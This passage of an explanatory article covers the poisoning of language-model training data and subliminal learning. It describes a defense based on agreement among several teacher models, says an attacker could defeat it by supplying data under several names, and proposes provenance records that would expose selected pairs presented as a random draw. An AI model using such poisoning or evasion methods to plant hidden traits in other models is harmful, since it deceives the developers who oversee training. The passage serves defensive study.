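Another test combined a useful skill, recognising what a user is asking for, with medical advice that was bad in some datasets and sound in others. The student recognised 86% to 88% of requests, compared with 66% for the original model. It gave bad medical advice 2.5% to 5% of the time, even when three of the four teachers had learned from bad advice. This low rate depended on requiring all four teachers to agree. When only three had to agree and three had learned from bad advice, the student gave bad advice 45% of the time.

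The method works much like giving each supplier one vote, so an attacker who sells data under several names can defeat it. It also doesn't remove a side effect that honest suppliers share. In the medical test, the teachers with the same kind of advice were trained on the same data and differed only in their random starting conditions. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show that independently collected datasets differ enough for the method to work, and they didn't test suppliers who know the rule. They also didn't report a test on data from logit-linear selection, though the method should in principle suppress the effect if only one supplier had used it.

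### What a provenance record would have to include

An ordinary provenance record wouldn't reveal any of this. All 25,000 selected pairs could come from a reputable public dataset, with every hash matching the original. It would help if the record also included which model generated the data and how someone selected the pairs.

With the name and exact version of the generating model, a company could determine whether that model shares a starting point with the one it plans to train. Subliminal learning is strongest when the two models do. An entry such as "ChatGPT, version unspecified" is too imprecise for this check. The record should also include the instructions the generating model received and any fine-tuning it had. Tang and colleagues found that two teacher models with about equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how their own training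 documents expressed the preference.

Recording who wrote the text isn't always enough either. In another of their experiments, the student wrote the training text and the teacher only supplied probabilities for each next token, but the student still picked up the teacher's preference. A complete record would therefore name every model that wrote the text or supplied probabilities for it.

A record of the selection should contain the full pool of candidates, the rule, any model and instruction the rule used, and the starting number for any random choice, so that the company can run the selection again. If a supplier claims to have drawn 25,000 pairs at random from 740,000, rerunning the draw with the recorded starting number should reproduce exactly those pairs. A random draw would share only about 840 pairs with the 25,000 that score highest for a given instruction, so an attacker would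 find it hard to pass off the highest-scoring pairs as a random draw.

This check doesn't work if the supplier wrote the pairs itself and can invent the pool too. It also wouldn't reveal the unintended effects of a rule chosen in good faith. For example, a supplier might keep only the most polite answers, and the company could reproduce that selection exactly without learning what else those answers had in common.
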